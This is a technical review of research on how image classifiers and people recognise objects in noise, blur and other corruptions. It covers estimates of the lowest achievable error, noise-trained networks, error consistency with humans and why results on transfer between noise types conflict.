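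Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, used a newer flow to generate pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. They put the lowest possible error for these pictures at 0.23%. Five network designs trained on 50,000 generated pictures reached 97.0% to 98.0% accuracy, so most of their errors were avoidable.

They also ran an experiment in which they added noise to the training images and tested on clean ones. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 5,000 images of generated animals, with a fifth held back for validation. The held-back images had the same noise as the training images. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so each sigma in the table would be half as large on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are averages over three runs.

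| Sigma in training | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on held-back noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.67% | 98.20% |
| 0.05 | 97.58% | 98.13% |
| 0.10 | 95.70% | 98.00% |
| 0.15 | 76.92% | 98.03% |

The last column shows that at σ = 0.15, the networks still classified 98% of new noisy images correctly, so the best possible error on such images can't be much above 2%. This contradicts Khorasani and colleagues' explanation that accuracy dropped to 76.92% because noise destroys the features classifiers need. Accuracy fell only on clean images, which suggests that the mismatch between training and testing caused the drop. The drop also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Training with noise doesn't always cause such a large drop, since the ImageNet network of Ford and colleagues lost only 3.5 points on clean images after training with much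 stronger noise.

The study also compares noise with changes in the proportions of the three classes, which hardly affected accuracy. It concludes that the type of change matters more than its size, as measured by a statistical divergence. But according to the appendix, the reported divergence depends only on the class proportions, not on the noise, so the experiment does not show that the two changes were of similar size. The appendix also mentions heavy smoothing of the class probabilities for the animal pictures. If the 0.23% figure comes from the smoothed probabilities, it is too high.

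That figure applies to clean images. The lowest possible error on noisy images is harder to calculate, because any noisy image could have come from a vast number of clean ones. Zhou (2026), in *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching*, gets round this problem when the signal is known and the background is random. The images were 40 by 40 pixels and showed soft blobs in random places, with noise at σ = 1.3. The task was to decide whether an image had a small extra blob in the centre.

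Zhou trained a network on 100,000 backgrounds without the signal to predict the noise in each image. Dividing the predicted noise by −σ² gives the slope of the logarithm of the image's probability density. Adding up these slopes in small steps, as the known signal is gradually subtracted from the image, shows how much more probable the image is with the signal than without it. Five steps were enough to closely match a much slower reference calculation. The method requires a signal that is added to the background, so it can't be used to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, which don't differ by a fixed pattern.

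### Natural photographs

The best possible error on natural photographs is unknown, with or without noise, because nobody knows the probability of every possible image. The two-pattern formula helps little, because it applies to known images and a classifier must classify photographs it has never seen.

Estimates from generated images can be far off. Theisen and colleagues estimated that the lowest possible error for CIFAR-10 was 2.46%, but a network had already reached 0.3%. No classifier can beat the true minimum, so the estimate must describe the generated images rather than the photographs. They also warn that their flow fitted CIFAR-10 poorly.

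Another approach estimates the lowest possible error from disagreement between people. If 40 of 50 people call an image an animal and 10 call it a vehicle, even the best answer will disagree with a fifth of them. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) averages this minority share over all the images. With about 50 answers per image for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the estimate was higher than an actual network's error of 0.05%. The likely reason is that the people saw images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came largely from the search terms used to find the full-size pictures. When scored against the people's answers instead, the network had an error level with the estimate or slightly above it.

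Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, use the original labels to correct the people's percentages. Their method changes only the percentages and keeps the images in the same order, from least to most likely to be an animal. The resulting estimates were far more plausible, but the method covers only two classes and relies on people having ranked the images correctly. Results can also vary widely with the choice of method. For emotion labels on text, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports a ratio meant to show how close a classifier is to the best achievable result. For the same classifier, the ratio ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the estimator, and a value above 1 would mean that the classifier beat the best possible one.

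Asking people to label noisy photographs would not solve the problem, because their disagreement would reflect the limits of human vision as well as the lost information. If people recognise an object at a noise level where a network fails, the image must still contain enough information to identify it, just as it must if another network succeeds. But if people fail too, a better classifier might still succeed. Experimenters also cannot apply a standard correction to human thresholds, because human efficiency depends on both the signal and the type of noise (Conrey and Gold, 2009).

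## People and networks recognising objects in rising noise

People can recognise objects in noise that makes a standard network fail. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, measured the difference with 800 greyscale photographs in 16 categories, such as hare, teapot and sports car. Twenty people saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose a category. Eight networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, did the same task after training on clean ImageNet photographs, which did not include the 800 test photographs.

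The difficulty depended on the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio (SSNR), written w in the formula

noisy image = w × image + (1 − w) × noise.

SSNR ranges from 0, which is only noise, to 1, which is only the photograph. One kind of noise was Gaussian and independent for each pixel, with a standard deviation of a sixth of the range from black to white. The other was correlated, so neighbouring pixels had similar values. To make it, Jang and colleagues treated the photographs as sums of light-and-dark waves, from broad to fine. They took the average strength of each wave over all 800 photographs, shifted the waves at random and added them up to produce a cloud-like pattern.

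Each person saw a photograph only once in each kind of noise, at one of 10 SSNRs, while the networks classified every photograph at 20 SSNRs. The noise threshold was the SSNR at which a fitted logistic curve reached 50% accuracy. A lower threshold is better because it means the person or network recognised objects in more noise.

| Noise | Threshold for people | Threshold for networks | Image strength that networks needed, relative to people |
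|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 0.255 | 0.535 | 3.4 times |
| Correlated noise | 0.315 | 0.446 | 1.8 times |

The last column compares values of w/(1 − w), the strength of the image relative to the noise. In pixel noise, this ratio is 0.34 at the threshold for people and 1.15 at the threshold for networks. If the photographs had kept their full contrast, these ratios would correspond to a sigma of about 0.49 for people and 0.15 for networks. Lowering the SSNR also fades the photograph, but fading alone can't explain why the networks failed in pixel noise, because they reached the same accuracy with fainter photographs in correlated noise.

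People did worse in correlated noise, while seven of the eight networks did worse in pixel noise. This reversal in the order of their thresholds is more informative than the gap between them. A network that wasted a fixed share of the information in every image would need more signal than a person, but it would still do worse in the same kind of noise as people do. Jang and colleagues did not match the strength of the two kinds of noise, and the order might not have reversed with a different scaling. The last column of the table would stay the same, however, because strengthening one kind of noise raises w/(1 − w) by the same factor for people and networks, so the networks' disadvantage would still be about twice as large in pixel noise as in correlated noise.

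Objects should be easier to recognise in pixel noise than in correlated noise, because pixel noise largely averages out over neighbouring pixels, while correlated noise makes neighbouring pixels too bright or too dark together. The thresholds for people fit this expectation, but the networks apparently did not combine information over large enough regions.

The networks' accuracy fell steeply between SSNRs of 0.6 and 0.4, and their answers became concentrated in a few categories. They strongly favoured "hare", "cat" and "couch" in pixel noise at an SSNR of 0.5 or below, and showed a similar bias towards "hare", "owl" and "cat" in correlated noise at 0.3 or below. People spread their mistakes over many categories, although they confused animals with one another more often. Such a bias can make results for a single category misleading, because a network that answers "hare" to every image gets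 every hare right.

### Training on heavy noise

Jang and colleagues next trained VGG-19, a 19-layer network already trained on ImageNet, on noisy versions of 20,800 other photographs from the 16 categories. When all the training photographs had the same SSNR, lowering it helped the network recognise new photographs in heavier noise but reduced its accuracy on clean ones. Mixing clean and noisy photographs avoided this loss, and worked best when the noisy ones had an SSNR of 0.2. At 0.1, the task became too difficult and the network learned less well.

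The final noise-trained network learned from clean photographs and from photographs with either kind of noise added, at SSNRs from 0.2 to 0.99. Its thresholds were lower than those of all 20 people in both kinds of noise. Like people, it did better in pixel noise than in correlated noise. The original VGG-19 had the same design but failed in much weaker noise, so its failure came mainly from its training. AlexNet and ResNet-152 improved similarly.

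Training on only pixel noise or only correlated noise did not help with the other kind. But networks trained on pixel noise performed well on salt-and-pepper noise, whereas Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues had reported in 2018 that training transferred very poorly between similar-looking noises.

To find where the improvement arose, Jang and colleagues compared each layer's response to a clean photograph with its response to the same photograph in noise. They recorded the threshold SSNR at which the correlation between the two responses reached 0.5. The standard and noise-trained versions of VGG-19 hardly differed in the first three layers. In the standard version, the threshold tended to rise from layer to layer, which means that noise had a greater effect on later layers. In the noise-trained version, the threshold fell by 0.017 per layer for pixel noise, or about 0.3 over the whole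 network, but by only 0.002 per layer for correlated noise. This pattern fits the averaging explanation, because later layers combine information from larger regions of the image. Noise training hardly changed the first layer's weights, so the network did not simply acquire a noise filter at its input.

### Which photographs are hard to recognise

Two observers with the same average threshold may still find different photographs difficult. In a second experiment, another 20 people watched each of the 800 photographs emerge from pixel noise, with the SSNR rising by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds. They stopped the sequence when they felt ready to name the object, and correct answers earned more money at lower SSNRs. About 90% of their answers were correct. To get comparable thresholds for a network, Jang and colleagues showed it each photograph with 50 different noise samples at each SSNR and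 found the SSNR at which it reached 90% accuracy.

The noise-trained network's thresholds had a correlation of 0.53 with people's, compared with 0.24 for a VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean photographs. Squaring these correlations shows that the noise-trained network accounted for about 28% of the variation between photographs, and the network trained on clean photographs for 6%. The correlation between people was 0.94, but it was calculated from the averages of two groups of ten. Averaging partly cancels out individual differences, so two individuals would probably agree less. The high correlation still means that some photographs are consistently harder for people than others, and the noise-trained network leaves most of these differences unexplained.

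The comparison omitted photographs that a network could not classify reliably even without noise, and cases where the correct category was the one the network assigned to pure noise. The standard network tended to classify pure noise as "bison" and the noise-trained one as "hare", so the noise-trained network still defaulted to a single category.

People also painted the parts of each photograph that had helped them decide. Jang and colleagues compared these areas with relevance maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. In heavy noise, only the noise-trained network's maps matched the painted areas reliably. In a commentary on the study, *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, Thompson (2021) notes that several researchers question the validity of such maps. The correlations between thresholds do not depend on the maps.

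Eight people provided usable brain scans while viewing 16 pictures without noise, in pixel noise and in correlated noise, with an SSNR of 0.4 for the noisy versions. A classifier learned to identify the object category from brain responses to the clean pictures. Using responses from early visual areas, it was most accurate for clean pictures, less accurate for pixel noise and least accurate for correlated noise. In higher areas, which respond to whole objects, pixel noise made no significant difference to its accuracy. The visual system therefore seems to remove pixel noise in stages, much as the noise-trained network does.

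Jang and colleagues also tested whether pictures that produced similar responses in the brain did so in each network. From the fourth layer on, the noise-trained network matched the brain better than the standard network did. This doesn't necessarily mean that it works like the brain. Noise disrupts the standard network's responses so badly that almost any network that still recognised the objects might match the brain better.

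### Weather and blur

Rain, snow and fog can hide objects, but they do not add an independent random number to each pixel. Jang and colleagues trained a version of VGG-19 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, using equal shares of clean photographs, pixel noise and correlated noise. They tested it on 102 web photographs of vehicles in bad weather and 102 in clear conditions. It did as well as the standard network in clear conditions and better in bad weather, especially where people rated the visual noise as moderate or strong. This is encouraging, but the test covered only eight kinds of vehicle, and Thompson points out that a study with two kinds of training noise is poorly suited to showing how widely the benefits generalise.

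Blur is more common than noise in human vision, because the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight network designs from scratch on grey ImageNet photographs. They trained one version of each network only on clean photographs. For a second version, about 69% of the photographs were clean and most of the rest were slightly blurred, to imitate out-of-focus objects in daily life. For a third, they used four blurred photographs for every clean one, with a blurring filter whose standard deviation was up to 8 pixels.

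Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 corruptions in an extended version of ImageNet-C. Networks trained on strong blur were far better in Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise, although they had never trained on noise. They also matched the brain responses from the 2021 noise experiment better than standard networks did. But strong blur training did not improve accuracy in simulated fog, frost or snow, and it helped only modestly against deliberate attacks, raising accuracy from 4.5% to 12% in one test.

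Training on blurred photographs probably improves performance in noise because the photographs have little fine detail, so a network has to learn to use broad patterns, which pixel noise damages less. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* reports that people recognise objects from a range of detail about 1.5 octaves wide, where each octave doubles the fineness, and that noise outside that range hardly affects them. Networks typically use about four octaves. Pixel noise contains all levels of detail, so much of it falls outside the range that people use but inside the range that networks use.

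Noise training seems to transfer less well than blur training. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained six networks on pixel noise and tested them on the same 19 corruptions. The networks became much better at recognising objects in other kinds of random noise but only slightly better with blurred images. Most corruptions that did not resemble noise remained about as difficult as before.

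### Viewing time, practice and the choice of images

A comparison of thresholds can favour either people or networks. In the 2021 threshold experiment, people saw each photograph for only 200 milliseconds, about the length of a single glance. The networks had no such limit, although most of them process an image in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Brief viewing is closer to that single pass, but it may also make people less accurate than usual.

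Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, varied the viewing time from 8.3 to 267 milliseconds. They used eight categories, so chance was 12.5%, and added uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to pixel values from 0 to 1. Across all images, people averaged about 40% correct after 17 milliseconds. After 267 milliseconds, they reached 91% on the noisy images, and Klein and colleagues suspect that even longer viewing might have helped. The more modern networks in the study averaged about 87% in the same noise, a four-point difference that could easily depend on the time limit.

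Klein and colleagues looked for levels of noise and blur that would reduce the networks' accuracy without affecting people more than necessary. They needed the networks to make enough mistakes to compare with people's, but this choice favours people in a comparison of accuracy.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a similar problem with cropped photographs. Researchers had selected the crops by testing people, cropping each photograph until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of correct answers fell by 0.71 for people but by only 0.14 for machines, which seemed to show that people depend on particular details that machines ignore. On crops selected by testing a machine, however, the drop was moderately large for the network and small for people.

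Another difference is that the noise-trained VGG-19 had seen thousands of photographs in the same kinds of noise as the test, while the people had no comparable training. In their 2025 study, Jang and Tong gave 20 people four sessions of about an hour, with 800 noisy photographs in total, and trained six networks on the same photographs. They measured thresholds with new photographs before and after the training. The noise-trained networks had significantly lower thresholds than people before practice (p = 0.025), but not after it (p = 0.40). This suggests that people's lack of practice accounts for at least part of the networks' lead in 2021, though the study tested too few networks to prove that people and networks had become equally good.

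The same study tested whether people had learned to ignore the noise or to recognise particular objects in it. Another 16 people practised only on animals, and 16 more only on objects such as teapots and jeeps. Everyone in the animal group improved on new photographs of animals, and 13 people in the object group improved on objects, but neither group improved significantly on the categories it had not practised. People had therefore learned mainly what the practised categories look like in noise, since learning to filter out the noise itself should have improved their performance on everything.

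Standard networks given the same restricted training improved on both practised and unpractised categories, though more on the practised ones. Jang and Tong then gave the networks preliminary training in moderate noise, until they did about as well as people had before practice. Further training in heavy noise then helped only with the practised categories, as it had with people. This may be because people already know how to deal with noise in general from everyday experience, while standard networks first have to learn it.

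Experiments with VGG-19 support this account. When Jang and Tong trained only the first four layers, the network improved on practised and unpractised categories alike, whereas training only layers 13 to 19 improved it mostly on the practised ones. Robustness to noise therefore seems to be partly general, in the early layers, and partly specific to particular objects, in the later ones. The evidence for people is indirect because the experiment measured their answers but not changes in their brains.

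### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

The eight networks that did so badly in 2021 were already several years old. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 networks, some of them much newer, with 90 people in 85,120 trials. They used 17 sets of altered images and again showed each image to people for 200 milliseconds. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, including the one with uniform noise. Larger training sets made the biggest difference, and some networks had learned from hundreds of millions of images.

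Changes to the training images also mattered. Three SimCLR networks, which learn from unlabelled images, did unusually well in uniform noise. Their training included cropping, colour changes and blur. Ordinary networks did just as well when Geirhos and colleagues trained them with the same changes, so learning without labels was not the cause. In five networks trained to withstand deliberate attacks, stronger training of this kind increased vulnerability to random distortions.

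More recent work also finds networks ahead of people on some distorted images. *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling* reports that people's efficiency relative to convolutional networks was 51% for letters in noise limited to a band of spatial frequencies, but only 13% and 9% for two kinds of scrambling.

Equal accuracy would not show that people and networks recognise objects in the same way, because they may fail on different images. But simply counting the images on which both are right or both are wrong exaggerates their similarity. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will agree in this sense on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the images. Researchers therefore use error consistency,

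κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Error consistency is 0 if two observers' mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts and 1 if both fail on exactly the same images. Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on five sets of images, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, but not on the 12 sets where networks beat people, which included uniform noise. Networks can therefore become more accurate in noise by processing images differently from people.

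Klein and colleagues tested whether people and networks make different mistakes because people have time to reconsider their first impression. If so, people should resemble networks most when they have just enough time to recognise the object, but error consistency between people and networks rose with viewing time and never exceeded about 0.4. Even after only 17 milliseconds of viewing, people agreed more with one another than with the networks. The differences therefore seem to arise early in visual processing, although the experiment could not completely rule out a role for later processing.

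When observers make few mistakes, a single image can greatly change their error consistency (κ). In an example from Klein and colleagues, two observers classify 99 images, share one mistake and each make one other. One more shared mistake raises κ from 0.49 to 0.66. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines how reliable such estimates are.

Error consistency also puts very accurate networks at a disadvantage, because a network that never fails cannot share people's mistakes. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated the highest error consistency with people that any classifier could reach on the 17 sets of images. The maximum was 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and the limit fell towards 0 as accuracy approached 100%. Higher accuracy therefore partly explains a low value for a network that beats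 people in noise.

Part of the remaining difference between people and networks may come from the input images. Wolff and colleagues took a large network trained on captioned pictures and blurred its test images, without training it further. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, close to the average of 0.43 between people. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. The most effective blur closely matched the loss of fine detail in human vision when an image is shown for 200 milliseconds. Without the blur, the network had more detail than people could see, and its higher accuracy depended partly on that detail. Blurring at test time also worked better than training on blurred images, which left error consistency well below 0.2 in Jang and Tong's 2024 study.

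Agreement between people and models still varies widely in newer tests, from 0.15 to 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports the highest figures, an error consistency of 0.54 to 0.59 on silhouettes for the strongest general-purpose AI models, which is above the average for pairs of people. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to fail on the same silhouettes as people, with a correlation of 0.81 between its correct answers and the share of people who were right. The correlation was only 0.53 for SigLIP, an image model that was more accurate than people. But the agreement on silhouettes may not carry over to noisy photographs. Silhouettes contain no noise, and in 2021 more accurate models already made mistakes more like people's on some kinds of images, including silhouettes, but not on images with uniform noise.

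## Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

Training on noisy images could teach a network to recognise objects in any noise, or only in the kind of noise used in training. Two experiments with almost the same network design gave opposite results.

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday classes. Nine networks were each trained on a single version of the photographs, such as blurred, rotated or noisy ones, and they generally beat people by a wide margin on that version. Two more networks were each trained on eight versions at once, which included either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise but not both. They did well on all eight, but scored only 11 to 14% on the kind of noise left out, where chance was 6.25%. Training on the other kind of noise had hardly helped. The images still contained plenty of information,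 since a network trained only on the missing noise scored above 70%.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned (trained further) a ResNet-50 that had already learned from clean ImageNet photographs. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to half of the images used for each weight update and left the rest clean. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, but accuracy also rose on the 12 corruptions that are not noise, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

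| Corruption | Accuracy before noise training | Accuracy after noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |

The three noise corruptions make up a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for about three fifths of the improvement. Most of the rest came from glass blur (which swaps nearby pixels at random), pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus blur, all of which alter fine detail.

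Rusak and colleagues chose σ by comparing scores on ImageNet-C itself, which slightly inflates the result. The choice of σ affected the scores. A network trained on a mixture of weaker noise, from σ = 0.08 to 0.38, scored 49.2% on the whole benchmark but only 45.2% with the noise corruptions excluded.

### How much noise it takes to cause an error

Rusak and colleagues also measured noise tolerance without relying on the benchmark's five severities. For each test image, they drew one sample of Gaussian noise, added it at very low strength and increased the strength until the network gave a wrong answer. The length of the noise vector at that strength is the image's breaking point, and the network's score is the median over all test images. Some images never produce an error, however strong the noise, and their breaking point counts as infinite. The median can still be finite when some values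 are infinite, but even one would make an average infinite.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Half with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Half with learned noise | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so by the formula σ√n a length of 39 corresponds to a sigma of about 0.10. The formula overestimates the length of strong noise, because clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 shortens it. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives a length of 194, but the average after clipping is about 135. The network in the last row therefore typically failed when the noise was about as strong as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.

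The score resembles a 50% noise threshold, since about half of the images have failed by the time the noise reaches the median. It is slightly stricter because an image counts as failed at the first error, even if the network would classify it correctly again in stronger noise.

Gaussian and uniform noise have almost identical breaking points in every row, so the benefit of Gaussian training carried over completely to uniform noise. This makes sense if the network adds up evidence over many pixels. The sum of many small, independent random numbers is approximately normal whatever their individual distributions, so only their variance matters.

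The learned noise shows the limits of that argument. A second, much smaller network, called the generator, produces this noise from normally distributed random numbers. Its filters are only one pixel wide, so the noise at one pixel does not depend on neighbouring pixels. Training adjusts the generator to make the classifier fail as often as possible. A rescaling step keeps the noise at a fixed length, so the generator cannot just make the noise stronger. It can only change how often each value occurs, for example by replacing many moderate values with a few large ones, which average out less well within a small filter. The resulting noise broke the standard network at a length of 15.7, well under half of what Gaussian noise required.

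To train a classifier against such noise, Rusak and colleagues alternately improved the generator and the classifier. Half of each batch was clean, 30% carried noise from the current generator and 20% carried noise from earlier versions. They also regularly replaced the generator with a new one trained from scratch. They included the earlier versions to keep the classifier from forgetting noise it had already learned to handle, and without them ImageNet-C accuracy fell from 51.1% to 48.9%.

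Training on learned noise raised the breaking point from 74.8 with plain Gaussian training to 136.7, an increase of more than 80%. But accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise, which cover blur, weather and digital artefacts, rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%.

Rusak and colleagues also let the generator coordinate neighbouring pixels, using filters three pixels wide in one layer. The noise then looked a little like snow, and accuracy on snow was 39%, compared with 36% for the one-pixel version. Average accuracy on the non-noise corruptions was slightly lower, at 47.0%.

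### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. Checking this claim requires putting both noise levels on the same scale. Geirhos and colleagues first reduced each photograph to 30% of its contrast, which squeezed pixel values between 0.35 and 0.65. They then added uniform noise between −w and w, with w up to 0.9. Dividing the noise's standard deviation by 0.3 gives the equivalent sigma for a full-contrast photograph.

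| Width w of the uniform noise | Equivalent sigma at full contrast |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.73 |

The last two figures ignore clipping, which affected 17% of pixels at w = 0.6 and 44% at w = 0.9. Training used eight noise levels equally often, including w = 0 and w = 0.05. Five of the eight were weaker than σ = 0.5, though the strongest was more than three times as strong as the noise in Rusak and colleagues' training. Heavy training noise does not rule out transfer either. In a 2021 study by Jang and colleagues, networks were trained at signal levels down to an equivalent σ of about 0.67, and those trained on pixel noise still did well with salt-and-pepper noise.

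A lack of clean training images is a weaker explanation. In Geirhos and colleagues' uniform-noise training, one in eight images had no noise, although these images were grey and low in contrast. The networks trained on eight versions apparently also saw ordinary colour photographs.

Fine-tuning probably helps, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch. But it isn't essential. Ford and colleagues trained their Inception v3 from scratch, adding Gaussian noise of random strength up to σ = 0.4 to every image, and its accuracy on impulse noise rose from 38.0% to 66.4%.

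The choice of corruptions does not resolve the conflict either. Rusak and colleagues' Gaussian training did not include impulse noise, yet it raised accuracy on impulse noise from 24% to 57%. Impulse noise is the closest match to the 2018 test among the 15 corruptions, so their average is not hiding a failure on the most relevant one.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, repeated the leave-one-out design on CIFAR-10, with corruptions at the usual benchmark severities. A network trained on every corruption except impulse noise reached 90.2% accuracy on impulse noise, compared with 54.3% for a standard network. Its training had included shot noise and speckle noise (which is stronger in brighter pixels), so training on other random noise seems to have helped. When fog was left out instead, training on the other corruptions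 made little difference, with 90.6% accuracy on fog compared with 90.0% for the standard network.

The reduced contrast in the 2018 experiment may also have mattered. All the photographs' pixel values were between 0.35 and 0.65, so the black and white pixels of salt-and-pepper noise stood out, and a network could learn to ignore them. Ignoring them doesn't help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel. At full contrast, many undamaged pixels are also nearly black or white, so the damaged ones are harder to detect. Neither group tested this, and no experiment has varied the differences between the two studies one at a time. The most likely explanation is that very strong noise and low contrast encouraged solutions that worked for only one kind of noise, especially in networks trained from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet.

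### JPEG compression of the test images

Training with Gaussian noise also gave different results in two studies of Inception v3. Ford and colleagues trained the model from scratch with noise up to σ = 0.4, while Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned it with noise fixed at σ = 0.4 and kept half of each batch clean. The table shows average accuracy on the published ImageNet-C files.

| Study and training | Three noise corruptions | Twelve other corruptions |
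|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, clean images | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Ford and colleagues, noisy images | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| Rusak and colleagues, clean images | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Rusak and colleagues, noisy images | 59.9% | 46.9% |

The two networks gained similar amounts on the corruptions other than noise, 4.0 and 4.9 percentage points. On noise, Ford and colleagues' network gained only about 4 points, while Rusak and colleagues' gained about 20. It is odd that a network trained on Gaussian noise improved so little on Gaussian noise.

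Ford and colleagues traced the problem to JPEG compression, which had been applied to the published test images after the noise was added. When they added the noise themselves without compressing the images, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the JPEG files, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. Compression did the most harm at the highest noise severity, where it cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%. In one example, the network correctly identified a noisy image of a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but classified it as a submarine after compression.

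People can hardly see the difference between the compressed and uncompressed versions. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and stores the finest detail in each block only roughly, so the noise values are no longer independent from pixel to pixel. The noise-trained network had apparently adapted to the exact statistics of uncompressed Gaussian noise, a much narrower skill than one would infer from its score on uncompressed images.

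Noise training does not always cause this weakness, since Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuned Inception v3 reached 60.8% on the compressed Gaussian-noise files. Their method differed in several ways, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference protected the model.

### Losses in fog and low contrast

Compression also hid losses in accuracy caused by noise training. When Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions directly, noise training reduced Inception v3's accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0% and on low-contrast images from 45.2% to 39.0%. On the compressed files, it reduced each accuracy figure by only 0.1 percentage points. The gap in fog nearly disappeared because compression lowered the standard network's accuracy to 52.4% but harmed the noise-trained network much less.

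The averages also hide large differences between severities.

| Corruption, applied directly | Standard Inception v3 | Noise-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, lowest severity | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| Fog, highest severity | 51.0% | 39.6% |
| Contrast, lowest severity | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Contrast, second-highest severity | 30.7% | 17.3% |

Accuracy fell even more on CIFAR-10, where training with noise of at most σ = 0.1 reduced it from 85.7% to 19.4% at the most severe contrast level.

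Yin and colleagues found similar losses with ResNet-50, the same design Rusak and colleagues used. They applied the corruptions directly, and noise training raised average accuracy on 12 ImageNet-C corruptions from 50.9% to 57.4% but lowered accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. Rusak and colleagues tested on the compressed files, where accuracy fell by only two points on fog and not at all on contrast. Their small losses may therefore be due as much to the test files as to their training method.

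### Broad patterns and fine detail

Yin and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses with Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones with low frequencies to fine ones with high frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while a photograph's strength is mostly in the low ones. As with linear models, training with noise should therefore make a network rely more on broad patterns. This helps when a corruption damages fine detail but makes the network more vulnerable to corruptions such as fog, which mainly change the broad patterns.

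Standard training does little to discourage a network from using fine detail, because fine detail helps it classify images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only high frequencies. People could see almost nothing in these images, yet the networks classified about half of them correctly.

Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies matter to a network by adding a single wave of fixed vector length to each test image and measuring the error rate. They repeated this for every wave to map the network's weaknesses. The standard CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. In a related test with random noise limited to the very lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors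 as the noise-trained one.

These tests show that noise training is associated with reliance on low frequencies. To test whether this reliance causes the pattern of gains and losses, Yin and colleagues trained another network without noise but with an input filter that removed fine detail. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five severities of each corruption.

| Test images | Standard network | Noise-trained network | Network with fine detail filtered out |
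|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

The filter changed every result in the same direction as noise training did. It worked better than noise training on glass blur and pixelation, which suggests that a reliance on broad patterns is enough to explain those gains. That reliance does not fully explain tolerance of noise, because the filter gained 7 percentage points on shot noise, compared with 25 for noise training. The noise-trained network must also have learned something about noise at the frequencies it still used.

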